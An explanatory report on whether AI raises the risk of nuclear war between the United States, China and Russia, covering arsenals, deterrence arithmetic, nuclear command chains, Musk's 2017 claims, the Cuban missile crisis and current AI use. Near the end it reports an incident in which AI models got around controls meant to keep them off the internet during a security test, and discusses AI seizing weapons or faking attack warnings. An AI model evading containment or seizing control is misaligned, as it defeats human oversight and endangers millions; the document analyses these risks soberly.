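# Does AI raise the risk of nuclear war between the United States, China and Russia?

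## What keeps the three powers from nuclear war, and by which routes could one begin?

The United States, Russia and China have the three largest nuclear arsenals, and their armed forces are all adopting artificial intelligence (AI). Strategists, computer scientists and officials disagree about whether AI makes a nuclear war among them more likely. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, gave a well-known version of the worry in 2017, when he wrote that a third world war might be started by an AI, rather than by national leaders, if the AI judged a first strike to be the most likely way to win. Assessing such a claim requires understanding how the nuclear peace works without AI, including what weapons the three states have, what holds them back, who gives the order to fire and how many minutes they have to do so.

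### The arsenals

Governments keep their warhead numbers secret, so every figure is an estimate. *World nuclear forces*, a chapter by Kristensen and Korda (2026) in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), puts Russia's military stockpile at about 4,400 warheads in January 2026 and China's at about 620. US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, gives Russia about 4,600. The United States and Russia together hold some 83 per cent of the world's 9,745 usable warheads, which puts the American stockpile at roughly 3,700. Each of the two countries has over 1,700 warheads deployed on missiles or at bomber bases, according to The News International's report of SIPRI's figures. The margin of error is noticeable, since largely the same people counted 4,012 deployed warheads worldwide for SIPRI and 3,912 for the Federation of American Scientists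 (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026).

Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads are on ballistic missiles ready to fire at short notice, and nearly all of them are American or Russian. China stores most of its warheads apart from its missiles. Kristensen and Korda think it may have placed a small number, perhaps up to 34, with operational forces.

But China is expanding its arsenal faster than any other nuclear power. It already has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either rival, and the US Department of Defense judged in 2025 that it had loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields. Mondo's *SAD poziva na novi nuklearni sporazum* (2026) reports that Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, told diplomats in Geneva in February 2026 that China was on course for more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. Even then, China would have only about a quarter as many as Russia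 or the United States has now, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

No treaty now limits the three powers' nuclear arsenals. New START, which Washington and Moscow signed in 2010, allowed each side up to 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and it expired on 5 February 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) recounts that inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and that Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023. Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year, but Donald Trump turned the offer down and asked for a treaty that included China, which refused. The treaty's expiry also ended the official declarations that outsiders had used to check their estimates.

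The three presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps towards limiting arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reported that in December there were still no arms control negotiations in any format.

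### Deterrence and stability

Deterrence by retaliation is the main restraint on the three powers. A first strike is the attack that opens a nuclear war, and a second strike is retaliation with the weapons that survive it. A state that is sure it can launch a second strike can warn any attacker that a first strike would lead to the destruction of the attacker's own country.

An attacker who hoped to avoid retaliation would aim at the enemy's nuclear weapons and command systems instead of its cities, a strategy called counterforce. If such a strike destroyed 95 per cent of the victim's stockpile, a figure chosen only for illustration, Russia would have 220 warheads left and China 31. Either number could kill many millions of people, but Chinese planners have far more reason to fear the next improvement in American tracking or missile defence, which helps explain why China is expanding its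 arsenal.

Weapons also differ in how likely they are to survive an attack. Submarines and mobile launchers can be hidden, but silos are fixed and their locations are known. Many modern missiles carry several warheads that can strike separate targets, so one attacking missile can threaten several silos, and a silo holding such a missile is a tempting target. Kristensen and Korda warn that leaders with many such missiles may feel pressed to launch them early in a crisis for fear of losing them.

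Strategic stability means that no nuclear power gains by striking first or by racing to build more weapons. Crisis stability, one part of this, means that neither side in a crisis feels pressed to strike before the other does. The economist Thomas Schelling showed in 1960 how that pressure can arise between two governments that both want peace, because each fears that the other will strike first out of fear.

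A little arithmetic makes the condition plain. Let *q* be the probability, in a leader's mind, that the enemy is about to attack. Let *A* be the damage the country suffers if it strikes first, from the enemy weapons it misses, and *B* the damage if it waits and the enemy strikes first. Striking costs *A* for certain; waiting costs *q* × *B* on average. Striking first looks better only when

*q* > *A* / *B*.

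If both sides' weapons are safe from attack, *A* is nearly as large as *B*, and the leader would have to be almost certain that missiles were coming before striking first. If a first strike could cut the damage to a third, a suspicion of a little over one in three would be enough. This crude calculation leaves out conscience, allies and the nuclear taboo, the norm against using nuclear weapons that has held since 1945. It also assumes that a leader could know *A* in advance, which no leader can. But it shows that a technology can do harm in two separate ways, by making hidden weapons easier to track, which lowers *A*, or by giving leaders bad information, which raises *q*.

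### From sensor to launch order

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the sensors, networks, people and procedures that warn of attack and carry a leader's orders to the forces. The American system is the best documented. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, describes how it would operate during an imagined Russian attack.

Infrared satellites detect the heat of missiles' rocket motors. Radars in Alaska, Greenland and England then look for the missiles, because the procedure requires evidence from independent kinds of sensor before anyone treats a warning as reliable. Officers assess the data in a first conference call. If the warning still appears real, they convene a missile attack conference, which brings in the president, the secretary of defence and the senior commanders.

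Only the US president has the authority to order a nuclear strike. A military aide always stays near the president with a briefcase that holds the war plans and communications equipment, and the president proves his identity with codes from a card. He can choose a prepared plan or ask for one adapted to the crisis. The Pentagon's command centre, working with Strategic Command, then turns his choice into a short encrypted order and sends it at once by satellite, radio and aircraft. The aircraft trail long antennas that send very low frequency signals to submarines under water.

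Crews check a launch order against sealed codes, and two people must act together to carry it out. Most American weapons also have electronic locks that open only with an authorised code. Bombers can turn back after take-off, but missiles cannot be recalled after launch.

All this has to happen within the flight time of the incoming missiles, which Hays gives as 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental attack and only minutes for some submarine-launched missiles. Detecting and assessing the attack and sending the order take up part of that time, and the president has the rest to decide. Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoirs that he would have had six minutes.

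Only a leader who means to fire before the enemy's warheads land, a practice known as launch on warning, has to decide within those minutes. The retired US Air Force general Jack Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, contrasts this with other cases in which leaders may have days or weeks to deliberate. A state whose submarines would survive an attack can wait to see whether the warning was real. The time pressure so prominent in arguments about AI is therefore partly a matter of policy.

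Designers of NC3 also have to ensure that the weapons always work when the president gives the order and never work when he has not. These demands conflict, because a shorter, more automatic chain from order to launch helps meet the first, while extra checks and signatures help meet the second. AI could serve either purpose.

Far less is publicly known about the Russian and Chinese chains of command. In Russia the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons, and in China that authority lies with the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs.

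### Who would fire first, and who would fire on warning

Of the three, only China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, a pledge that dates from its first test in 1964. The US Department of Defense suspects that China might not keep the pledge if a conventional attack endangered its nuclear forces. The United States reserves the right to use nuclear weapons first in extreme circumstances, to defend itself or its allies. Russia's doctrine of November 2024 allows a nuclear response to a conventional attack that critically threatens the sovereignty or territory of Russia or Belarus. Kristensen and Korda read it as covering more cases than the 2020 version.

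Russian doctrine is fairly open about launch on warning and lists reliable information that ballistic missiles are on their way among the conditions for nuclear use. American policy is deliberately vague. Hays describes plans that contain elements of firing on warning, firing after the first explosions, and riding out the whole attack before replying, so that no enemy can know which to expect. China long relied on riding out an attack, which suited a force that kept its warheads in storage. But it is now building an early-warning system, and Kristensen and Korda see its new silos as a step towards the high-alert posture that the United States and Russia have kept for decades. If they are right, three states rather than two will have to tell a real attack from a false alarm within minutes.

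### Four routes to war

*Deliberate nuclear war* is nuclear war that a leader chooses to start. It includes limited use, for example if Russia, close to losing a war with NATO in the Baltic, exploded one small warhead over an airbase to make the alliance stop. It also includes pre-emptive attacks, which a leader launches believing that an enemy strike is imminent, and preventive attacks, which are meant to stop a threat expected later.

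*Inadvertent nuclear war* results from conventional or cyber operations whose nuclear consequences nobody intended. For example, American aircraft defending Taiwan might bomb command posts that control both conventional and nuclear Chinese missiles, leading Beijing to conclude that Washington has begun to disarm it. Systems that serve both conventional and nuclear forces are common. Hays notes that the AEHF satellites, which the United States has certified for carrying nuclear orders, carry ordinary military traffic most of the time, so an enemy could attack them for ordinary military reasons.

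*Accidental nuclear war* starts from a false alarm or a malfunction when no attack is under way. For example, a software fault could show 200 missiles over the Arctic and lead a president to retaliate. Serious false alarms have occurred several times, though none has led to a launch.

*Unauthorised nuclear war* starts with an order from someone, or something, that has no right to give it. For example, an intruder could slip a valid-looking launch message into a military network, and a submarine crew could obey it. The two-person rule and the electronic locks are meant to prevent this. Musk's war would belong here if the AI had seized control of the weapons. If a government had given it that control beforehand, the war would be harder to classify, because the launch would have had official authority but no human would have decided on it.

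These categories overlap because some describe the act and others the cause. A president deceived by a false alarm still gives the order on purpose, but analysts usually classify the war as accidental because of its cause. In the Taiwan example, a Chinese leader would also make a deliberate choice at the last step. He would be right that bombs were falling on his command posts and wrong only about the reason.

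For any scenario, it helps to ask whether an authorised person gave the order and whether that person's beliefs were correct. A rule that a human must approve every launch guards against launches that no authorised person ordered. It does not protect against an authorised person who has been misled, which is much of the concern about AI.

### Three things called AI

Pattern-recognition software learns from many examples how to sort new sensor data. It might tell a missile plume from sunlight on a cloud, or a missile launcher from a lorry, and it returns a label with a score. It is least reliable on things unlike its examples. Nobody has ever recorded a massed nuclear attack, so engineers have to train it on test launches and simulations.

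A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that is trained on very large amounts of text and reasons and answers in words. It could summarise intelligence, interpret an enemy's intentions or draft a list of responses. Its mistakes may be harder to spot because they are written as fluent argument. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) warns that commanders under pressure may receive AI-generated lists of options that leave out more creative solutions. It also warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence.

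An AI agent, today usually an LLM with access to other software, pursues a goal through a series of steps without having to ask permission at each one, so it can act on a mistake before a person has reviewed it. Shanahan thinks it will be much harder to enforce prohibitions on advanced agents than to direct them towards particular tasks.

Pattern recognition and LLMs are decision support as long as a person decides what to do with their output. Decision support is software that gathers, sorts or interprets information, or proposes options. An agent can act on its own unless its designers keep a human in the loop, which means that the system cannot act until somebody approves. Kristensen and Korda assume that AI in nuclear command now does mostly support work, such as predicting when equipment needs maintenance. But each of the three kinds of AI could be used at several more sensitive points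 in the chain.

| Link in the chain | Pattern recognition | LLM that advises | Agent that acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the other side's forces | Finds launchers and submarines in images and sonar | Summarises intelligence about intentions | Steers satellites and drones towards likely targets |
| Warning of attack | Sorts missiles from decoys and natural glare | Explains conflicting data to the officers in conference | Reassigns sensors when some go blind |
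| Decision | Supplies the estimate of how certain the attack is | Drafts and ranks the options | Orders a launch itself, if a state ever allowed it |
| Passing the order | Detects jamming and intrusion | Turns the chosen option into detailed plans | Reroutes messages around damaged links |

Some of these uses, including reassigning sensors and automatically managing communications, resemble American modernisation plans that Hays describes, while others are only possibilities.

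AI can also influence a decision to use nuclear weapons from outside the nuclear chain of command. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, by Shanahan's count, and many ordinary military networks feed into them or could. An LLM might write an intelligence summary at a headquarters with no nuclear role, and an officer might repeat its conclusion to the president during a missile attack conference. Shanahan worries that nobody on the call would know where the conclusion came from, and he wants officials to disclose any such use of AI when they prepare nuclear options.

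## Is Musk right that no state would start a nuclear war on purpose?

Musk never quite said that no state would start a nuclear war on purpose. Journalists inferred the claim from a few short Twitter posts he wrote on 4 September 2017, and some stated it more strongly than he had. It is still worth testing, because anyone who expects a machine rather than a president to start the next world war has to believe that presidents will not start it themselves.

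### What Musk wrote, and what others made of it

Vladimir Putin prompted the posts. On 1 September 2017 he marked the start of the Russian school year with a public lesson in the Yaroslavl region, which more than a million pupils were due to watch online, according to the Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017). He told students that whoever takes the lead in AI "will be the ruler of the world". AP's *Putin* (2017) also reported that he called a monopoly on the technology "strongly undesirable" and promised to share Russia's know-how with other countries.

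Three days later, Musk shared an article about the speech with the words "It begins" (Newshub, 2017). In the posts that followed, which Futurism's *AI Goes to War* reproduces, he named China, Russia and, soon, every country with strong computer science, and wrote, "Competition for AI superiority at national level most likely cause of WW3 imo" (in my opinion). This claim is about rivalry between governments, and it could be true even if no AI ever launched a weapon.

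He then wrote, in what The Jakarta Post (2017) describes as a reply to a follower, that an AI, rather than any country's leaders, might start the war "if it decides that a prepemptive strike is most probable path to victory". Neither post mentions nuclear weapons, but most readers assumed that he meant a nuclear strike, which is reasonable for a world war among these powers. He also seems to have used "preemptive" for any first strike, whether or not an enemy attack was imminent.

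Other users asked Musk about North Korea, which had tested what it called a hydrogen bomb the day before. Musk was not very worried. "NK launching a nuclear missile would be suicide for their leadership", he wrote, because South Korea, the United States and China would invade and end the regime immediately. He also thought North Korea had no alliances that could drag the world into a war. He was wrong about the alliances, because China and North Korea have had a mutual defence treaty since 1961 (Russia signed one with North Korea in 2024). But his argument that a launch would be suicide is ordinary deterrence theory.

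Silicon Republic went further, reporting that Musk did not think the United States, China or Russia would start a nuclear conflict on purpose. He may well have believed that, as his view of North Korea suggests, but the post the site quoted does not contain that claim. The Jakarta Post made a smaller error that also changed the meaning, printing "maybe not initiated by the country leaders". Musk had raised the possibility that an AI would start the war, which does not imply that no state would start one on purpose.

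His later remarks don't fit the stronger version well. In October 2022, he argued that Russia would use battlefield nuclear weapons rather than lose Crimea, and Fortune (2022) counted him among those warning of a third world war. Using those weapons would be a leader's decision, with no AI involved. Three years later, a user of X complained that governments had become bad at governing because nuclear weapons prevent war between major powers. Musk replied, "War is inevitable. 5 years, 10 at most." PTC News' *Major global conflict, potentially even a nuclear one, possible within a decade* (2025) reported the remark on 2 December 2025.

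India Weekly's *Elon Musk warns a major war could happen within the next decade* notes that Musk did not say what kind of war he was predicting or what would cause it. When users asked Grok, the chatbot of his company xAI, it suggested Taiwan, Ukraine and civil wars in Europe, but it was guessing from his older statements. Musk also did not say whether AI had any part in his prediction, or whether he was disputing the user's view that nuclear weapons keep the peace. His reply reads as if he was, since he answered that view with a flat prediction of war.

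In 2026 he sounded more hopeful. He told The Economist that an age of abundance was the most likely outcome by 2036, "assuming that there's not World War III", according to *Musk Predicts* in The Trumpet, a religious magazine. This treats war as unlikely, which contradicts his forecast that it was inevitable by 2035, so his forecasts are poor evidence. Al Bayan's *تحذير خطير من إيلون ماسك.. 3 كوارث مرعبة تهدد بقاء البشر* reports that later that year he listed a nuclear world war and a runaway superintelligent AI as two separate dangers to civilisation.

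### The argument in premises

The 2017 posts still contain an argument that many people find plausible. Filled out with the press paraphrase, it goes like this:

1. Fear of retaliation deters the leaders of the United States, China and Russia, so none of them would start a nuclear war on purpose.
2. An AI could gain the power to launch nuclear weapons, or to bring about a launch by people.
3. An AI in that position might judge a first strike to be the best path to victory.

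If all three claims are true, a nuclear war among these states would more probably begin with an AI than with a leader. Musk's statement that an AI *may* start the war depends only on the claims about AI. The claim about leaders is also needed to conclude that AI is the most likely cause. If that claim is false, AI could still be dangerous, but it would add to the existing danger of a leader starting a nuclear war, and it might do most of its harm by changing what leaders believe or how their wars are going.

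There is also some tension within the argument. If retaliation makes a first strike suicidal for Putin, a strike ordered by a Russian AI would be just as destructive for Russia. Anyone who believes that leaders would not start a nuclear war on purpose, but that an AI might, has to explain why the AI would reason differently. It might not care about the cities that the enemy would destroy in reply, have a narrower idea of victory than any president has, or believe that it could find every enemy submarine. Each of these is possible, but none follows just from a machine making the choice.

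### What speaks for the leaders

A single American ballistic-missile submarine carries about 90 warheads, so a Russian or Chinese leader who destroyed every silo, every bomber and all but one of the submarines at sea could still lose most of his large cities. Even a leader who is neither wise nor kind can see that no gain from a surprise attack in peacetime would come close to making up for that loss.

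The limited historical record is consistent with Musk's claim. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, when no other country had one to retaliate with. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since, although nuclear powers have fought and lost several wars. When Chinese troops routed American forces in Korea in late 1950, President Harry Truman told reporters that the bomb was under active consideration, but he did not use it. The United States withdrew from Vietnam and the Soviet Union withdrew from Afghanistan without using nuclear weapons, although their enemies had none.

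Those defeats are evidence that more than fear of retaliation restrained leaders. North Vietnam could not have struck American cities, although the United States did have to consider how the Soviet Union and China might respond. Scholars who study the nuclear taboo argue that leaders had also come to regard the weapons as unusable, partly for moral reasons and partly because of what allies and voters would think. If they are right, leaders are more restrained than they would be if they weighed only their likely losses.

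Two of the three powers have also fought each other directly. Soviet and Chinese troops clashed on their border in March 1969, and that August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to an attack on China's nuclear installations. The Chinese leadership took the danger seriously enough to leave Beijing for a time. The two governments eventually negotiated. So a preventive attack was at least thinkable in Moscow, though the Soviet Union did not carry one out.

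This long peace is only limited evidence about the risk of nuclear war. If the chance of nuclear war had been one in a hundred every year since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, the world would still have had a little under an even chance of getting to 2026 without one. Eight decades without nuclear war rule out a very high yearly risk, but we can't tell from them whether the risk is tiny or high enough that a nuclear war will probably kill many of today's children. Also, none of these defeats threatened the losing state's survival. The United States could leave Vietnam, and the Soviet Union Afghanistan, without fearing an invasion. Russia did lose control of Chechnya, which it considered its own territory, in 1996, but the separatists there could not overthrow the government in Moscow.

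### A small nuclear weapon in a losing war

In the same lesson in Yaroslavl, Putin said that drones would fight future wars and that a side that had lost its drones would have no choice but to surrender, according to Silicon Republic. But a nuclear power that had lost its drones could use its nuclear weapons instead of surrendering.

A state could explode one or a few small nuclear weapons, over a battlefield, an airbase or empty sea, to frighten the other side into stopping. The threat of all-out retaliation is poor at deterring this, because an American president who answered one small warhead over a Baltic airbase by destroying Russian cities would lose American cities within the hour. A Russian leader might judge that no president would do it, and he could be right. He would then have to fear a smaller reply, such as a conventional attack on his forces or a nuclear strike of the same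 size, and the risk that neither government could stop the escalation that followed.

A leader who is losing a war also gives up less by starting a nuclear war than a leader at peace would, because his alternative is a defeat in which he may lose his office or his life. Gambling on a small chance of rescue can then look sensible to him even when it is terrible for his country. He doesn't have to be mad or misled by a false warning to take that gamble.

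Russia has around 2,000 tactical nuclear weapons, according to US intelligence estimates reported by Fortune. These have shorter ranges and usually smaller warheads than intercontinental missiles. The United States evidently does not trust deterrence alone to prevent their use. Around the end of 2019, it put a low-yield warhead on some of its submarine-launched missiles so that it could answer a limited Russian strike without launching a much larger one. Critics replied that Russian radar operators could not tell whether a missile carried a small warhead or large ones.

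Russia's November 2024 doctrine widened the conditions under which it could deliberately use nuclear weapons first. The 2020 version allowed a nuclear reply to a conventional attack only when the existence of the state was in danger, but the new wording extends this to critical threats. The new text also treats aggression by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support as a joint attack by both, a description that fits Ukraine and its Western suppliers.

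But a published doctrine is also a threat, written to influence its readers. Ukraine fired American-made ballistic missiles into Russia's Bryansk region on the day that Putin approved the doctrine. He answered two days later with a new type of missile that carried no nuclear warhead. Ukrainian troops were holding part of the Kursk region at the time, and in June 2025 Ukrainian drones wrecked several of the bombers in Russia's nuclear force. Russia did not use nuclear weapons in response to any of this. The episodes show that Putin's real threshold is higher than a literal reader of the doctrine might have feared, but not how much higher, because the Russian army was advancing in Ukraine for most of that period.

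### The scare of autumn 2022

The Russian army had been in much worse shape two years earlier. In September 2022 Ukrainian forces broke through in the Kharkiv region and recaptured more ground in days than Russia had taken in months. Putin called up 300,000 reservists and said he would use all available means to defend Russian territory and was not bluffing. At the end of the month he declared four more Ukrainian regions part of Russia, including areas that Ukrainian troops were about to recapture.

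American officials worried most about Kherson, in the south, where some 30,000 Russian soldiers risked being trapped on the western bank of the Dnipro. The journalist Bob Woodward reported in *War* (2024) that the White House put the chance of Russian nuclear use at 50 per cent if Ukraine encircled these troops, up from earlier estimates of 5 and 10 per cent. American intelligence had picked up conversations in which senior Russian officers discussed when and how the army might use a tactical nuclear weapon. President Joe Biden told party donors on 6 October 2022 that the risk of Armageddon was the highest since the Cuban missile crisis.

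Washington tried to dissuade Putin from using nuclear weapons. The defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, warned his Russian counterpart, and American officials asked China and India to speak out against their use. Xi Jinping did so in early November. The Russian army then withdrew across the river in fairly good order, and the encirclement that the estimate depended on never happened.

This episode doesn't settle whether a leader would start a nuclear war on purpose. The 50 per cent figure was an estimate of the chance that Putin would use nuclear weapons if a large part of his army collapsed, and analysts had no series of similar cases from which to calculate it. US officials said repeatedly in public that they saw no sign of Russia preparing its nuclear weapons for use. Putin also had good reason to make Washington anxious, because anxious officials might send Ukraine fewer weapons, and some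 of Biden's critics think Putin succeeded in this. Outside observers would have struggled to tell a bluff from a real intention until the last days before an attack.

Still, the people with the best access to intelligence treated deliberate nuclear use as possible. William Burns, then director of the CIA, said in 2024 that there had been a genuine risk of it. That risk, which did not depend on AI, is probably the strongest evidence since the Cold War against the claim that leaders would not deliberately use nuclear weapons.

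### Fear, and risks taken on purpose

A leader who is not losing anything may still strike because he expects the enemy to strike first. How certain he has to be depends on how many enemy weapons he could destroy, and the search for hidden launchers and submarines could change that number. Governments have seriously considered striking first. In September 1961, when the Soviet Union had only a handful of intercontinental missiles and was threatening the Western position in Berlin, Carl Kaysen of the White House staff wrote a memorandum on a small surprise attack against Soviet nuclear forces, for use if fighting over the city was about to become general war. John F. Kennedy asked his generals questions about such an attack but never ordered one. Even Kaysen's optimistic version allowed that surviving Soviet weapons might kill millions of Americans.

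Thomas Schelling described another way in which governments that do not want a nuclear war can choose to come close to one. A threat to destroy both countries over a small dispute is hard to believe, since nobody would want to carry it out. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling argued that nuclear weapons can still influence such disputes through "the threat that leaves something to chance". Without choosing war, a government can take a step that creates some risk of events getting out of control, such as sending warships into a blockade, and leave the other side to decide whether to back down.

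He later compared it to two mountaineers roped together near a cliff, with a prize for whoever holds out longer. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but either can move about on the loose stones near the edge, and the one more afraid of slipping will give in.

The reasoning can be put into a simple inequality. Let *V* be the value to a leader of winning the dispute, *C* the cost to him of a nuclear war, and *p* the probability that standing firm leads to war. If the other side will otherwise yield, and giving in counts as zero, standing firm looks better when (1 − *p*) × *V* is greater than *p* × *C*, or

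*p* < *V* / (*V* + *C*).

If war would be 99 times as bad as victory would be good, a leader can accept any risk of war below one in a hundred. Ten confrontations at that level would carry a combined risk of nearly 10 per cent, without anyone deciding to fight a nuclear war. The formula also assumes that leaders can estimate *p*, but the method works by giving up some control over that probability.

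### Kennedy's choices in October 1962

The Cuban missile crisis is the best-documented case, because Kennedy secretly taped many of the meetings. On 16 October 1962 his advisers showed him photographs of Soviet missile sites being built in Cuba. Over the following days, he and his advisers discussed a diplomatic approach, a naval blockade, air strikes on the missiles, a wider air campaign and an invasion. Nobody seriously argued for starting with a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. In that sense they behaved as the optimistic view of leaders predicts.

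Kennedy knew that several of the options could still lead to nuclear war. On 19 October the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, pressed him to bomb the sites. He answered that the Soviets might then seize West Berlin, which Western troops could not hold with conventional weapons. That would leave him only the choice of firing nuclear weapons, he said, "which is a hell of an alternative". Kennedy badly wanted to avoid a nuclear war, but he could see how events might lead him to start one himself.

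Kennedy chose the blockade, largely because it left the next move to Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, and gave both men time to think. It was also the kind of threat Schelling described, since ships might collide or a captain might open fire. When Kennedy announced the blockade on 22 October, he added that he would regard any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against a country in the Western Hemisphere as a Soviet attack on the United States, and would retaliate in full.

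The worst day was 27 October. A Soviet missile battery in Cuba shot down an American U-2 reconnaissance aircraft and killed its pilot, and the officers who gave the order had no permission from Moscow. Kennedy's advisers had agreed earlier in the week that the United States would bomb the battery responsible if this happened. The Joint Chiefs wanted a large air attack by the 29th and an invasion a week later. Kennedy put off any reprisal. That evening his brother Robert told the Soviet ambassador privately that American missiles in Turkey would be gone within months, and the next day Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw the Soviet missiles from Cuba.

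The Americans believed there were around 10,000 Soviet troops on the island. There were some 40,000, and the Americans did not know that they had nearly 100 tactical nuclear warheads for use against an invasion. Moscow had ordered its commander not to fire them without permission, but the warheads had no electronic locks to stop him. If Kennedy had taken the Chiefs' advice, American marines might have landed under nuclear fire, and Kennedy would have had to decide within hours how to respond.

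During the night of 26 October, the Cuban leader Fidel Castro wrote to Khrushchev that if the Americans invaded Cuba, the Soviet Union must never allow them to be the first to use nuclear weapons. Khrushchev understood this as a proposal to strike first, and he told Castro afterwards that it would have started a world war. Castro did not control the missiles, but he was a head of government who had recommended deliberate nuclear war in writing and expected it to destroy his own country.

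Some historians credit good judgement for the peaceful end of the Cuban missile crisis, pointing out that Kennedy and Khrushchev both backed away from war as soon as they felt they were losing control of events. Others stress how much depended on luck and on the men involved. Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's adviser and speechwriter, recalled that the president put the odds of war at "between one out of three and even". These readings can both be true, because Kennedy would not choose nuclear war for its own sake but accepted a risk of it that he himself thought enormous.

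### How far the claim holds, and what the rest of the argument needs

Musk's claim holds very well for an unprovoked, all-out attack. No leader of the three states has had a good reason to launch one since their rivals acquired forces that could survive it, and there is no sign that any has wanted to. The claim is much weaker for limited nuclear use by a leader facing ruinous defeat, which the US government considered a real possibility as recently as 2022. It is weaker still for a leader who believes, in a crisis, that an attack is on its way. As a general statement, the claim is false, or at least not safe to rely on.

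This weakens Musk's own claim less than the journalists' paraphrases of it, since his post said only that an AI might be the one to start the war. But it removes the main reason for thinking that an AI is more likely than a president to start one. It also means that AI could help cause a nuclear war without launching or even recommending anything. For example, an army with better drones could push a nuclear-armed enemy towards the kind of defeat that American officials feared at Kherson.

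An AI would need the power to start the war itself, and Musk has recently argued how it might get that power. At a conference in Los Angeles in September 2026, he said it would be bad if AI took control of military systems and launched a nuclear bomb, according to AGI's *Allarme Musk* (2026). He cited an incident that July in which OpenAI's models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet during a security test. When someone objected that the military systems have no internet connection, Musk replied that they must still receive occasional software updates, according to *马斯克警告：AI控制军事系统发射核弹风险“太糟糕”* (2026), an item on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网.

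Musk has a point about updates. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, reached a plant without an internet connection, probably on portable drives. But getting malicious code into a network is much easier than producing a valid launch order that two crew members will accept and carry out. To judge that risk, one would need to know which systems take outside software, who checks it, and whether an intruder in one could forge an order or only disrupt communications. An AI that could not forge an order might still fake signs of an attack convincingly enough that a president orders a launch. That danger depends on how far officers and leaders rely on AI-made assessments, and what else they check before believing them. A government could also give an AI the authority to fire. That risk depends on the government's policies and the engineering of its systems rather than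 on hackers' skill.

The claim that an AI would then judge a first strike the best path to victory needs different evidence. Researchers can put language models in charge of imaginary countries and count how often they use nuclear weapons. Such tests are relevant only if the model has information about what retaliation would do to its own side, has peaceful options that might work, and would behave the same way with real weapons. The model would also have to be one that could plausibly influence a launch decision, because Musk's scenario requires a single system that has that influence and would choose to strike first.

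## How much AI is in the three states' nuclear systems today?

No government has published a list of where it uses AI in its nuclear systems. Outsiders rely on commanders' speeches, procurement notices, company announcements and analysts' guesses about what a given weapon would need. These sources vary widely in reliability, so this section grades the claims drawn from them. A claim is official if a government or one of its commanders made it, reported if journalists, companies or researchers describe a particular project, and inferred if an analyst bases it only on what a system has to do. Official claims can also be wrong, because commanders want to protect their budgets and impress their enemies.

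The widest recent survey is Saalman's *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (SIPRI, February 2026), which draws on official documents, technical journals, news and industry reports. It does not cover Russia, so the Russian evidence is more scattered.

It is also hard to say what counts as AI. The American Minuteman III missile steers itself with an inertial navigation system, but Saalman does not count this as AI because the missile's software does not learn or adapt. Warning radars have used fixed rules to track objects automatically for decades, and a contractor selling an upgrade might well call the upgraded system AI.

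| Use | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning of attack | Simple AI in some sensors (reported) | Research on combining radar data and predicting missile paths (reported); use in the warning network (inferred) | Use in newer radars (inferred) |
| Advice to commanders | Strategic Command plans to use it (official) | Experiments with chatbots and war games, with no known nuclear role (reported) | Analysis software at the national command centre (official, hard to check) |
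| Communications and cyber defence | Cyber defence of NC3 (reported) | Software to detect cyber threats, for a military support branch (reported) | Unclear |
| Missiles, bombers and torpedoes | Bomber maintenance and sensor pods (reported) | Guidance of dual-capable missiles (inferred) | A nuclear torpedo that steers itself (official); how far it relies on AI is unclear |
| Warheads | Modelling, design and inspection (official) | Related research at the weapons laboratory (reported) | Unclear |

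### The United States

Strategic Command has said publicly that it wants AI for decision support. In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then its commander, called AI a "force multiplier" and ruled out letting it make nuclear decisions. He said the command's headquarters did not have a "WOPR", the computer that takes over the American arsenal in the film *WarGames*. He hoped AI would get options to the president in minutes instead of hours, according to Warrior Maven's *Pentagon Stratcom Commander Says Humans Will Control Nuclear Weapons*.

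That gain would matter mostly in a slow crisis. If the president wanted a strike a week into a war in Europe or Asia and no prepared plan covered it, staff would have to work out targets, weapons, routes and likely casualties, which software could help them do faster.

Cotton told the Senate in March 2025 that his command "will use" AI to speed up human decisions. He also said it needed more data scientists, and he spoke of chances to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture" (ML is machine learning). His remarks suggest that most of the work lay ahead. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* paraphrases his successor, Admiral Richard Correll, as wanting the armed forces to build in AI for "decision and warfighting advantage". But Correll was talking about warfare in general, with many examples from Ukraine, so his remark is weak evidence about nuclear command.

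More AI seems to be in use in early warning. The American system is semi-automated, with software detecting and tracking possible launches and human operators interpreting the results (Agahi, 2026, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*). Simpler forms of AI already work in some of the more than 200 components of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), including early-warning sensors, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command*. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it was a missile.

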